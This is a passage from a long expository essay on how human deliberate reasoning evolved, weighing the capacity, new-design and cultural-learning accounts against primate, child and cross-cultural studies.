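Evans later softened this view. By 2008 he accepted that many animals have some higher-level control over responses that a stimulus would otherwise trigger. In 2013 he and Keith Stanovich defined Type 2 thinking, their name for what System 2 does, as thinking that requires working memory and keeps an imagined situation separate from beliefs about the real one. They considered late evolution and human uniqueness typical of such thinking but not part of its definition. An ape that keeps two possible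 hiding places in mind may therefore have a limited form of Type 2 thinking.

Carruthers went further in explaining how old parts could produce System 2. In his account, deliberate thought consists of repeated cycles of System 1, and the cycles run on the machinery that animals use to control movement. Suppose someone is working out how to get a wardrobe round a bend in the stairs:

1. System 1 suggests an action, such as tipping the wardrobe on its side.
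2. The brain prepares the commands for the movement but keeps them from reaching the muscles.
3. A copy of the commands goes to the systems that predict how a movement will look and feel, which normally help to correct movements under way. The prediction becomes a mental image.
4. Attention keeps the image active in working memory, where the processes that respond to real sights and sounds can respond to it.
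5. Those processes react. The person notices that the wardrobe would hit the banister, remembers that its doors come off, and feels discouraged or hopeful.
6. The reaction leads System 1 to suggest another action, and the cycle starts again.

Speaking is also an action, so people can rehearse a sentence and hear it as inner speech. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 might say inwardly that twenty seventeens are 340. Hearing this prompts the next step, that four seventeens are 68, and then the sum, 408. System 1 produces each step, following an order learned at school. The process is slow because the steps go through working memory one at a time.

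If Carruthers is right, System 2 is a new use of System 1. Other primates can probably predict movements, direct attention and hold an image in mind to some degree. His doubts about animal metacognition are compatible with this, since an animal could rehearse an action and react to the image without knowing that it was uncertain.

Some evidence suggests that people use inner speech in this way. In 2001 Alan Baddeley and colleagues found that people who had to alternate between adding and subtracting became slower when they had to keep repeating familiar words aloud. Inner speech seems to help people keep their place in a sequence. But this result does not show that all deliberate thought depends on images and inner speech. Some philosophers think people can also reason consciously with abstract ideas that have no sensory form.

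### Practice that frees attention

A loop of this kind works better when each step needs little attention. Shine and Shine (2014), in *Delegation to automaticity*, proposed that humans shift practised tasks to automatic control more readily than other species do. They suggest that the cortex manages a new task flexibly at first. The basal ganglia, clusters of neurons deep in the brain that receive signals about reward, then help train the cerebellum to run the task, which frees the cortex for other tasks.

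They trace this ability to walking upright, which requires constant small corrections. An early hominin that had to concentrate on its balance would have been slow to notice a predator, so selection would have favoured individuals that could balance automatically. The circuits that made this possible could later have taken over routine steps in thought.

The explanation based on upright walking is doubtful, because hominins walked upright more than a million years before their brains began to grow quickly, and birds have walked on two legs for far longer. The proposal about delegation does not depend on that explanation, but Shine and Shine offer no direct comparison between humans and apes, and many species form habits with practice. To test this, researchers could train people and chimpanzees on the same sequence of movements until both made equally few errors, then give them a second task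 to do at the same time. If the chimpanzees' performance on the sequence fell much further than the people's, the chimpanzees would have delegated less of it to automatic control.

If humans delegate more readily than apes, they could reason through more steps with the same working memory. This readiness to delegate might be a by-product of a larger cerebellum, which would fit the scaling view. It might also come from a change in how practice alters the brain, which would be closer to a new learning rule.

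### How far the escape clause goes

Apes can probably weigh two pieces of evidence, discount one that turns out to be misleading, and look for more when they need it. The case that they plan hours ahead is weaker, because associative learning can explain most of the results.

Apes also fail some tests that young children pass. Laland and Seed describe one in which a treat could drop from either of two exits. Children aged three or four learned to put a hand under both, but apes did not. In another test, apes learned to steer food away from a hole that would trap it. When experimenters changed the apparatus so that the same part did a different job, most chimpanzees did not adjust, while preschool children usually did. Laland and Seed find little support for the idea that animals reason in a general way about causes they cannot see. The tests that apes pass need only a step or two, whereas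 someone doing long multiplication has to work out a result, remember it and use it in the next step.

Even these limited abilities weaken the short-time argument. All the great apes look before choosing when they lack information, and some macaques can monitor their own uncertainty. The simplest explanation is that these abilities go back to the common ancestor of humans and macaques, which lived about 25 million years ago. Mulcahy and Call used similar reasoning to date the beginnings of planning to more than 14 million years ago. If System 2 did need a new design, it may have had far more than six to eight million years to evolve.

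However, the exception does little to help people who think a new design evolved after the split, because the more apes can do, the less such a design would have had to add. On Carruthers's account, our last common ancestor may already have had the loop but gone round it only once or twice before losing track. The short-time argument would then apply only to whatever lets people keep going.

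## How more capacity could produce a new kind of thinking

An ape that can weigh two clues but loses track of a longer problem may simply be unable to hold enough in mind at once. Cantlon and Piantadosi made the fullest case for this explanation in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024). They argue that human thought became different in kind because evolution raised one general quantity, information capacity. This is how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time.

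They oppose what they call "silver bullet" theories, which trace human intelligence to one special ability, such as grammar or understanding other minds. People have to learn language, mathematics and toolmaking. An inborn device for grammar would do little to help someone make a spear, but memory, attention and learning speed affect everything a person does. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon says the psychological differences between humans and other primates are "a matter of degree" but lead to differences in kind.

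If this is right, System 2 needed no new design. Other primates should have some success at the tasks that supposedly set humans apart, and people should do better than other primates even on very simple tests of learning and memory. A modest increase in capacity should also be able to make whole classes of problems solvable.

### Partial success

Other primates can often do short versions of tasks but fail longer ones. In one imitation study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied one-stage and two-stage solutions to a puzzle box, but only children aged three and four copied a three-stage solution. Chimpanzees use around 20 kinds of tool, usually by applying one object directly to another. Animals in the wild seldom use one tool to make another.

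Language training shows a similar limit. Researchers compared a two-year-old child with an eight-year-old bonobo, both raised around people who communicated with them through speech and a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes, the smallest units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than it produced. It could tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water, so it was using word order. It struggled with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which has simple word order but names more things to remember. This looks more like a shortage of memory than a lack of grammar, though the evidence comes from one bonobo.

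But partial success is a weak test of the theory. An animal may solve the short version of a problem by a method that could never solve the long one, just as an ape may pick up the right tool because it has learned to value that tool, not because it has a plan.

### Gaps on simple tasks

Tests of simple learning use arbitrary objects, so a special talent for language or social life should not help much. In oddity learning, an animal sees three objects, two of them alike, and finds food under the odd one out. Cats and raccoons were still at chance after 4,800 trials. Chimpanzees reached 60% accuracy within 1,152 trials and 90% after 2,208. Children aged three to five reached 90% in about 203 trials, and six-year-olds in about 96. Cantlon and Piantadosi write that the younger children needed a fifth as many trials as the chimpanzees, but by their own figures it was about an eleventh.

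*Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collected 108 experiments in which 14 species of birds and mammals had to tell short sequences apart, such as a red light followed by a green one and the reverse. Rats can learn to distinguish two single stimuli in 10 to 50 trials but may need thousands to distinguish two sequences. The team also repeated a pigeon experiment with people, who passed 95% accuracy within 25 trials per sequence. The pigeons had needed 1,000 trials per sequence to reach 85%.

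Some of the clearest comparisons with other primates are these:

| Task | Other primates | People |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the odd object, trials to 90% accuracy | Chimpanzees 2,208; monkeys 3,508 | Aged 3–5, about 203; aged 6, about 96 |
| Telling tone sequences apart, trials per sequence | Macaques 400, to reach 70% | 30, to reach 90% |
| Touching the places of six briefly shown numerals in order | Trained chimpanzees 65% correct | 80% correct |
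| Repeating a sequence of places | Baboons consistently above chance at three and four items | Above chance up to six items |
| Finding matching pairs of face-down cards | Chimpanzees and macaques track fewer than four cards | Over 12 cards |

Chimpanzees came closest to people on the numeral task. They had already learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order. A screen then flashed several numerals for less than a second, and the chimpanzees had to touch the places where the numerals had been. After a year of practice, about 10,000 trials, they were generally within the human range with five numerals but fell behind with six.

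Differences in learning speed can also lead animals to solve the same problem in different ways. In reversal learning, an animal learns that food is always under one of two objects, and then the experimenter moves it to the other. Apes learn a general strategy of switching objects when the food stops coming, while lemurs and their relatives tend to learn each reversal from scratch. This fits the idea that a difference in degree can produce a difference in kind, but nobody has shown that limited capacity keeps lemurs from finding the strategy.

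### What a count of trials measures

A child can learn oddity tasks quickly for reasons other than capacity. In *Children's Performance on “Animal Tests” of Oddity* (1996), Overman, Bachevalier and colleagues gave children the task without words, using procedures developed for monkeys. Children up to about six years old did worse than older ones, but those who had struggled mastered the task rapidly once the experimenters explained it. A few words can replace many trials, and experimenters can't give a chimpanzee the same explanation.

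The number of trials an animal needs also depends on the procedure. Thomas and Frost (1983) describe an experiment with a different kind of oddity problem, in which apes needed 530 to 640 trials and monkeys 940 to 2,060. The order of the species stayed the same, but the apes needed less than a third as many trials as the chimpanzees in the table. The elevenfold gap between chimpanzees and young children is therefore not a reliable measure of how much their minds differ.

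Ghirlanda and colleagues considered whether instructions had biased their comparison of sequence learning in people and animals. They pointed out that instructions usually tell people how to respond, not which response is correct, and that animals get hundreds or thousands of practice trials with the equipment, which the totals don't include. This answers part of the concern, but people also have years of experience with songs, alphabets and phone numbers, and may assume without being told that order matters.

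Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, tested how much that assumption contributes. An experimenter dropped two items in sequence into an opaque tube. Each was either a ball of paper towel or a reward. If the towel went in first and the reward second, the towel blocked the tube and the reward stayed there. After any other sequence, the tube held no reward. The participant could point to the tube or choose a smaller reward elsewhere. In one version, the experimenter tipped up the tube and any reward inside fell out. In the other, the experimenter opened a separate box, which had no physical connection with the tube but also held a reward only when the towel had gone in first and the reward second.

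Adults chose correctly in 81% of trials when the tube itself delivered the reward and in 69% when it did not. Children chose correctly in 78% and 52%. Without this physical connection, ten-year-olds did no better than three-year-olds, and children caught up only at 11. So this task, supposedly trivial for adults, was hard for children until they could work out what it was about.

One chimpanzee, Masindi, learned the version of the tube test with the physical connection after 324 trials. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* had found that bonobos failed to learn a similar task with coloured screens. Reindl and colleagues report that the bonobos had 2,400 trials. Five people tested on the same task averaged 79% correct after about 22 trials. The comparison between Masindi and the bonobos is suggestive at best, because no chimpanzee completed the other version of the tube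 test.

Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) replied in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* that no chimpanzee had succeeded within the planned 300 trials, whereas people had learned much faster. This is true of the people who learned, but only 4 of the 77 adults met the criterion in the 12 trials they were given. The experiment still shows a gap between humans and chimpanzees, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is.

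### Storing more, or storing order

Ghirlanda and colleagues explain the gap differently from Cantlon and Piantadosi. They think other animals do not store the order of arbitrary events at all. Instead, each event leaves a memory trace whose strength, *m*, grows at a rate of *r*₁(1 − *m*) during the event and shrinks at a rate of *r*₂*m* afterward. The animal judges a sequence by the traces that remain at the end.

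Suppose the trace of a light closes four-fifths of the gap to its maximum of 1 while that light is on, and halves while another light is on. The sequence AB then leaves a trace of 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, while BA leaves the reverse. BB leaves no trace for A and 0.96 for B. If we plot each sequence's two traces as a point on a graph, AB lies 0.43 from BB, 0.57 from BA and 0.98 from AA. Sequences whose points lie close together should be hard to tell apart, and animals confuse AB most with BB, less with BA and least with AA. With fitted rates, the model predicted performance in 68 data sets with an average error of 5.9%.

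Longer-lasting memories would make the two sequences harder to distinguish. If a trace lost only a tenth of its strength while the other light was on, AB would leave traces of 0.72 and 0.8, and BA would leave 0.8 and 0.72. The two sequences would be only 0.11 apart when they ended. An animal would have to either read its traces more precisely, which could count as extra capacity, or store each event with its position. *Sequence representation as an early step in the evolution of language* calls the second option faithful sequence representation. It would be a small new design, because it would change how memory encodes events.

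Ghirlanda and colleagues also found no significant difference in learning speed among the animal species they compared (p = 0.20). This fits poorly with a theory in which capacity rises steadily with the number of neurons, but the comparison was rough and included no great apes.

Lind and colleagues suggest a better test than counting trials. An animal that relies on fading memory traces should find AB easy to tell from A alone, harder to tell from BA and hardest to tell from B alone. An animal that stores order should find all three about equally easy. If chimpanzees found them about equally easy in a task they understood, they would already have the same kind of memory as humans, but less of it.

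### How much memory a pattern needs

Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model of rule learning to show how a little more memory could make new problems solvable. The model searches for a short program that generates the data it is given. If it finds a program shorter than the data, it has found a pattern and can continue it. Otherwise, it can only memorise the data.

A program can produce the sequence abbabbabb by pairing b with b, putting an a in front and repeating the result three times. In the model's notation, this is repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 3). To see when such a program is shorter than the sequence it produces, we can count each operation, letter and number as one unit. This score is a simplification and may differ from the one used in the model.

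| Sequence | Letters | Program | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABAB | 4 | repeat(pair(A, B), 2) | 5 |
| ABABAB | 6 | repeat(pair(A, B), 3) | 5 |
| abbabb | 6 | repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 2) | 7 |
| abbabbabb | 9 | repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 3) | 7 |

A program that generates ABAB is longer than the sequence, so memorising the letters is more efficient. One more repetition makes the program worthwhile. A rule with a longer repeating unit, such as ABB, needs a longer sequence before it saves any memory. A learner that could hold only five letters would see ABBAB and have no reason to look for a rule. Memory also sets a more basic limit, because a learner that could hold only three letters of ABAB at a time would see ABA and could not notice that AB occurred twice.

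Cantlon and Piantadosi ran the comparison for every possible sequence, using a richer set of operations, including alternation and reversal. They found that short sequences generally had no program shorter than the data. Patterns became detectable once the learner could use more than four or five items, and with fewer, even an ideal learner would find little structure in the world.

The model shows that a small increase in memory can have a large effect, but its learner already has the operation "repeat". Without it, a program would have to build abbabbabb from pairs inside pairs, which takes 17 units for nine letters, and extra memory would not help. The model therefore shows that memory is necessary for finding rules, but not that it is enough. Cantlon and Piantadosi think that other primates share the basic operations, including repetition, and their argument depends on this.

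The position of the threshold is also a problem, because chimpanzees can remember five numerals, about the number at which patterns should start to appear. The numeral task may overstate their general memory, since they had practised the same nine symbols in the same order for a year. But if a threshold of four or five items separates apes from people, researchers need to show that apes fall below it with new material.

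Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to a theorem from the 1960s. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*) as the length of its input, *n*, increases, the computer can recognise only patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states could recognise. It cannot, for instance, check whether any number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. In this case, more memory does produce a new kind of ability. However, the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, and every brain has a fixed amount of memory, so strictly speaking the theorem does not separate humans from chimpanzees.

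### The case for a new ability

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that Darwin was wrong to see only a difference of degree between human and other animal minds. They thought that other animals can respond to relations they perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but cannot reason about relations between relations. Analogies require this kind of reasoning, since seeing that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse involves comparing two relations.

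According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they expected this one ability to influence abstract thinking, causal reasoning, metacognition and understanding of other minds. Their theory therefore avoids the objection that an ability specific to one domain cannot explain advances in others. Being able to compare relations would help in almost every domain, much as having more capacity would.

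Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that an analogy may just demand more memory, because it involves four things at once. They cite a scheme in which children handle relations among two things at age two, three things at five and four things at 11. Yet they also suggest that children become able to use rules with four items between the ages of three and five. A theory that explains abilities by a memory threshold should predict when children cross it, but these two estimates for four items are at least six years apart.

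Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues proposed in 2022 that humans have internal languages whose symbols the mind combines into programs. The program for a square could be "draw a line, turn a right angle, repeat four times". This resembles the rule-learning model, but Dehaene's group thinks the languages themselves are uniquely human, whereas Cantlon and Piantadosi think people mainly have more room for such programs.

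The group's best-known evidence is a geometry task that Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and colleagues published in 2021. Participants saw six four-sided shapes and had to pick the odd one out, which had one corner moved. People found this much easier when the shapes were regular, such as squares or rectangles, than when they had no equal sides or right angles. French adults, kindergartners and unschooled Himba adults in Namibia all showed this advantage. Baboons could learn to find an odd image, but even after long training they did no better with regular shapes. Their choices resembled those of an artificial neural network that compares images by appearance, while people's choices fitted a model that used exact properties such as parallel sides.

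A shortage of memory does not obviously explain this result, because all six shapes stay on the screen. Cantlon and Piantadosi say it is unclear whether such limits come from memory or from the algorithms other species can learn. They could also argue that comparing sides and angles takes capacity even when nothing has to be remembered. The experiment tested baboons, not apes, so it cannot show that the difference arose after the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

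### Nested sequences

Researchers have often proposed that only humans are capable of recursion, which means placing one structure inside another of the same kind. In "the mouse the cat chased ran", the clause about the cat sits inside the clause about the mouse. Brackets nest in the same way in ( [ ] ), where the last bracket to open is the first to close.

Stephen Ferrigno, Cantlon, Piantadosi and a colleague tested the ability to nest symbols, without using words, in 2020. They taught American adults and children, Indigenous adults from the Bolivian Amazon, and macaques to produce sequences of symbols. The training sequences fitted both a nested rule and a simpler one based on each symbol's position. Given new combinations of the symbols, all the human groups tended to nest them, but the macaques did so only after additional training. Children with better working memory used the nested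 rule more often.

*Recursive sequence generation in crows* later reported that crows did at least as well as the macaques. These results are evidence against the idea that only a human brain can produce nested sequences. They are weaker evidence against Chomsky's account of merge, because merge builds groups with an internal structure, and the experiments checked only whether the animals put symbols in the right order. An animal can often do that without building such groups, for example by learning which symbols come early and which come late.

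Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, investigated how people handle sequences of nested pairs. In theory, the most convenient memory for nesting is a stack, which works like a pile of plates. Someone who puts down A, B and C can take them off as C, B and A, closing each pair in the right order. A queue gives items back in the order they arrived, so it suits sequences that repeat, such as A B C A B C. To reverse a list held in a queue, a person has to search from the beginning each time, going through three items to reach C, two to reach B and one to reach A.

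Ferrigno and colleagues found that adults learned both repeating and nested sequences, but apparently produced the nested ones by searching an ordinary list, or queue, over and over. For three pairs, this takes six search steps instead of three, and for six pairs it takes 21 instead of six. If people use a queue, nested sequences should be harder than repeating ones, and the pauses between touches should get shorter as the searches do. The researchers found evidence of both.

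This supports the view that people did not need a special memory device for nesting, at least in this artificial task. They needed a reliable memory for order and enough control to keep searching. *The language faculty that wasn't* similarly proposes that people handle recursion in language with general sequence-learning abilities. That would also explain why people soon get lost in sentences with clauses inside clauses inside clauses. But Ghirlanda and colleagues think other animals lack a reliable memory for order, so that memory could itself have required a new brain design, even if people did not need a stack.

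### Analogies with and without symbols

In the usual test of relations between relations, an animal sees two identical circles and should then choose two identical squares over a triangle and a star, even though neither pair contains a circle. Most primates without special training fail, as do many children under five. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can succeed, and children under four do better when they have a word for the relation.

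A token may help by saving memory, as the capacity theory predicts. If tokens label the two circles "same" and the two squares "same", the chimpanzee can compare two labels instead of four shapes. But someone who agrees with Penn and his co-authors can answer that matching two labels is no longer comparing relations. The token may have turned a problem the animal could not solve into a simpler one.

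Success without tokens is therefore more informative. Crows have passed versions of the test that used colour, shape and size, and in a different comparison, apes performed about as well as three-year-old children. Kennedy (2006) tested four monkeys by hiding food under one of several cups of different sizes, then letting each monkey search under the cup of corresponding size in its own set. Three failed the early stages, and the fourth scored above chance on every task, including those with new cups. One success shows that a monkey can pass, though this monkey may have learned to pick the largest or smallest cup in each set without comparing the sets as a whole.

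Children's failures also have more than one cause. Reindl and colleagues cite experiments in which four-year-olds passed the test after practising simpler matching, without being told the rule. Others did better when the experimenter presented the problem as a story about causes. Their memory is unlikely to have grown during the session. They had probably been matching objects and learned to look at relations instead. Apes may make the same mistake for longer.

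### Does a threshold explain the failures?

Low capacity explains a failure only if someone can measure capacity independently of that failure. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that this is difficult because measurements vary with the task and people can use words and rules to compress information. The figures they collect do not suggest a single quantity. People and trained chimpanzees differ by about one numeral in one task, while an estimate for picture memory gives people 50 times the capacity of baboons. At the end of the paper, they write that evolution doubled human capacity, but they do not derive that figure. They also link capacity to densely packed neurons, although counts suggest that humans have more cortical neurons than apes, not more densely packed ones.

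The theory is better supported by cases in which the same individual faces different memory loads. Adults who have to remember something else while solving analogies start to match objects instead of relations, as young children do. The bonobo that understood word order failed when a request named more things. A limit on memory explains these failures because it predicts what will make the same individual do better or worse. It explains much less about why the baboons did no better with right angles, or why the animals still confuse AB with BB after thousands of trials.

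A difference of degree could have large effects even without a sharp threshold. Suppose one species gets each step of a problem right 98% of the time and another 90% of the time. They would solve a two-step problem 96% and 81% of the time, and an observer might call them similar. On a 20-step problem, the figures would be 67% and 12%. These per-step rates are invented, and nobody has measured them in apes. But the calculation shows how an ape could seem to reason in the tests it passes and still usually fail at a task like long multiplication.

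Researchers could separate memory from other limits by giving chimpanzees that can handle five numerals a pattern to continue, such as ABABAB. One group would see the symbols one at a time, and the other would see them all at once. If the second group found the rule and the first did not, more memory would be enough to explain the difference. If both groups failed even after learning that the task was about patterns, the chimpanzees would probably lack an operation such as "repeat" or a way of storing order. Gaining either might have required very little new brain design, so a span of only a few million years would not rule it out.

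## Language and culture as the source of deliberate reasoning

People who multiply 17 by 24 use a method that someone else invented long ago and a teacher taught them, along with the numerals. We may learn much of System 2 from others in the same way. If so, a person who grew up without other people might reason little better than an ape, and neither a new brain design nor a larger brain would be enough to explain deliberate thought.

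### How culture accumulates

Many animals learn from each other, but people also build on what they learn, which researchers call cumulative culture. One generation may devise a way of counting, a later one may add written numerals, and a still later one may find a procedure for multiplying them, without anyone having to repeat the earlier discoveries.

Chimpanzees also have local traditions, and primatologists have long argued over whether these count as culture. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* recounts Christophe Boesch's complaint that researchers wanted proof that an ape tradition had spread by imitation or teaching, but took this for granted with human traditions.

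Culture can change much faster than genes, which pass only from parents to children. A mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 15,000 years to spread through 10,000 people. A technique can pass to anybody willing to learn it, so if everyone who knew it taught one new person a year, 10,000 people would know it within 14 years. Few techniques spread so smoothly, but even one that took ten generations would spread far faster than the mutation.

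Scores on reasoning tests have risen too fast for natural selection to be the cause. James Flynn showed that IQ scores in many industrial countries rose by roughly three points a decade during the twentieth century, with especially large gains on abstract puzzles. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich points out that scores in rural American towns rose sharply when schools, roads and railways connected them to the rest of the country. Better food and more practice with tests may explain part of these gains.

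The few million years since the split therefore limit the evolution of whatever allows people to learn part of System 2, but not the learned part itself. MacLean (2016) separates the question of how cumulative culture has changed human thinking from how humans became so cultural, and the second question is still about evolution.

### The same tests for apes and toddlers

According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and children use these skills to acquire other cognitive skills. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. The hypothesis predicted that the children would do better than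 the apes only on the social tasks, whereas greater general intelligence should have put them ahead on every kind of task.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach food | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding food from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
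| Pointing to a cup with food in it | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The totals fit the hypothesis well. However, the social total is the average of three scales, and one of them has a single task, copying a demonstrated solution, which each participant tried only three times. That task alone accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees. Without it, the children would have scored about 69% and the chimpanzees about 49%.

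The physical results were also mixed. Children were better at judging causes, but chimpanzees were far better at using the stick. Herrmann and colleagues accepted that the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The children were also better at holding back a response, and in all three species individuals with more restraint did better on the physical tasks. These results make it harder to treat social learning as the only early difference.

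The equal physical scores are weaker evidence against general intelligence than they seem. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 13 macaques and five baboons, which scored about as well as the apes. Chimpanzees did better than the macaques on space and causality, but the causality difference came mainly from the stick task, which no monkey solved. The macaques did better than both apes on the tasks meant to measure understanding of other minds, largely because they often looked where the experimenter looked. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results in ravens.

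A chimpanzee's brain is more than twice as heavy as a baboon's. If the tests hardly separate the two species, they could also miss a large difference in general ability between humans and apes. The tests also compared toddlers with apes, most of which were much older. Schmitt and colleagues suggested testing human adults, who would presumably do far better on the physical tasks.

The social gap between children and apes is open to a different objection, because people ran the tests. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) object that children spend their lives following human looks and gestures, while most of the tested apes grew up in institutions. In an earlier experiment on using a person's pointing to find food, children did better than apes on average, but the only two apes raised in human surroundings matched the children. In another, apes seemed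 less willing than infants to point at things from a distance, but the apes' food was six metres away and the infants' toys were less than two metres away. When Leavens and a different team put food closer to 166 chimpanzees, about half signalled from where they were, much as the infants had.

Herrmann and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Their apes approached new people and objects more boldly than the children did, so shyness does not explain the gap, and in earlier studies apes had not clearly done better when another ape replaced the human. They also noted that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. But pet dogs live with people, so this also fits Leavens and colleagues' explanation.

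Other evidence suggests that children depend heavily on learning from others. Laland and Seed report that two-year-olds quickly learn to use a tool by watching somebody else. Until they are eight or nine, however, children do no better than other flexible tool users at making a tool without help, such as by bending a wire into a hook, which a crow has also done. Children also copy useless steps that chimpanzees leave out, such as tapping a box before raking out the reward. Copying every step is a good way to learn a long procedure when the learner cannot tell which steps matter.

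### What people inherit and what they learn

Supporters of the cultural view disagree about how much biological evolution was needed. Michael Tomasello, who worked on the ape–toddler study, thinks the crucial change was in motives. In his view, people want to share attention and goals, so two people building a shelter each know what they are doing together. Tomasello (2007) credits the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky with the idea that human thinking differs because people learn and work through others, not because they have "more individual brainpower".

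Vygotsky also proposed how conversation could become System 2. An adult first guides a child through a task in words. Later, the child gives the same instructions aloud when alone, and eventually says them silently. Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska (2024), in *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming*, describe this as a shift from using speech to control other people's behaviour to using it to control one's own. This process would explain where the inner speech in Carruthers's loop comes from. The child may already have been able to rehearse an action, but other people supplied the sentences and the order in which to use them.

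Henrich puts more weight on accumulated know-how. He cites European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia, who often could not find food or make suitable clothes where local people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers' brains were as large as anyone's, but they lacked the local knowledge. He also cites studies of Pacific islands that found more sophisticated fishing tools in larger populations. These cases show that survival depends on knowledge passed down from others, though they provide less evidence about whether the explorers reasoned any worse.

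Cecilia Heyes makes the strongest claim for culture, arguing that it supplies ways of thinking as well as things to think about. She calls these ways of thinking "cognitive gadgets". Reading is the clearest example, since nobody is born with it and it changes how people process marks on a page. Heyes thinks that language, understanding other minds and the human form of metacognition developed in much the same way. In her account, genes mainly contribute a friendlier temperament, more attention to faces and voices, and stronger versions of the general learning and control that other animals have. Apes that look before choosing seem to have some metacognition without being taught, so only the fuller human form could be a gadget.

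These differences affect the short-time argument. Herrmann and colleagues thought the crucial social skills had probably not evolved in *Homo erectus* one to two million years ago. If so, a large set of new social abilities would have had even less time to evolve than the argument allows. A stronger motive to share attention, however, might need only a few genetic changes, and Heyes's additions are mostly adjustments to what apes already have.

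### Logic problems and schooling

If deliberate reasoning is partly a cultural skill, it should vary with what people have had the chance to learn. The Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria looked for such variation in Central Asia in the early 1930s, as collectivisation was changing village life. In *The Making of Mind*, he describes five groups, ranging from illiterate women in remote villages to people already involved in the new economy.

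Luria told one peasant that bears are always white where there is always snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there were. The peasant, who had seen only black bears, replied, "I do not talk of what I have not seen." Luria told another peasant that there were no camels in Germany and that a certain city was in Germany. This peasant thought a large city should have camels and, when pressed, suggested that the place might be a village without room for them.

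In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander used these interviews to argue that people are not born with formal logic, but start with weaker abilities and become good at abstract reasoning if they absorb a culture that practises it. This is in tension with the short-time argument he made in the same essay. If the villagers had difficulty because they lacked a tradition of abstract thought, brain size was not the cause, and a larger brain cannot be all that separates people who solve such problems from apes.

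The interviews do not show that the villagers were unable to reason. The first peasant added that an old man who had seen a white bear there could be believed, which is a sensible rule about testimony. The second looked for a fact about the city that would explain an absence of camels. Both declined to treat a stranger's statement as true for the sake of argument, which children practice often in school.

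Researchers later found similar answers among unschooled people in Liberia and Mexico. Cole and Scribner (1974) asked Liberian participants to repeat the problems. Some had changed a problem to fit the facts they knew and then solved their own version, while others gave arbitrary answers or relied on general knowledge. Setting a logic problem in an imaginary world, where what people know does not apply, can be enough to help unschooled people solve it.

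Reading and writing may matter less to deliberate reasoning than schooling does. Many of the Vai of Liberia learn their own script outside school, so Scribner and Cole could study literacy and schooling separately in *Literacy without Schooling*. They questioned the belief that literacy inevitably transforms thinking. In their later work, schooling improved how people explained their answers to logic problems more than knowing the Vai script did.

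In *The cultural construction of “executive function”*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested executive function, which is closer to System 2. Executive function is the deliberate control of thought and behaviour, including working memory and the ability to hold back a response. The team tested 76 children in Britain and 73 in Bolivia who had limited schooling. They also tested two groups of children from closely related peoples on the border of Namibia and Angola, 70 who attended good schools and 64 who had never attended school.

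In one task, children sorted cards by colour and then had to switch to sorting by shape. Nearly all British children could do this by five. Among children over ten, 35% of the unschooled African group kept sorting by the first rule, compared with 2% of the schooled African group and none of the British. In another task, almost all the British and schooled African children could repeat at least two words in reverse order. Many in the other two groups could not, even after up to four explanations.

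The comparison within Africa is the most informative because the two groups had similar backgrounds. It is observational, though, and families that send their children to school may differ in other ways. Kroupin and colleagues do not conclude that unschooled children lack self-control. Ten-year-olds there look after younger siblings and livestock, which takes sustained attention, and a child from Boston would probably be worse at herding goats than they are.

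The memory results also affect the capacity theory. In Britain, 35% of the children could repeat more than four unrelated words, but only 3% of the 207 children in the other groups could, even though they were older on average. In Cantlon and Piantadosi's model, looking for patterns becomes worthwhile only when memory can hold more than four or five items. If many people reach that capacity only after learning to rehearse words silently, education accounts for some of the apparent gap in capacity between humans and apes. Unschooled adults still plan and argue far beyond anything an ape does, so school can explain only part of human System 2.

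### Growing up without a language

Everyone in these studies spoke a language. Some deaf people grow up without one because they cannot hear speech and nobody around them signs. They have human brains and live among people with a culture, so researchers can study them to separate the effects of language from those of the rest of a human upbringing.

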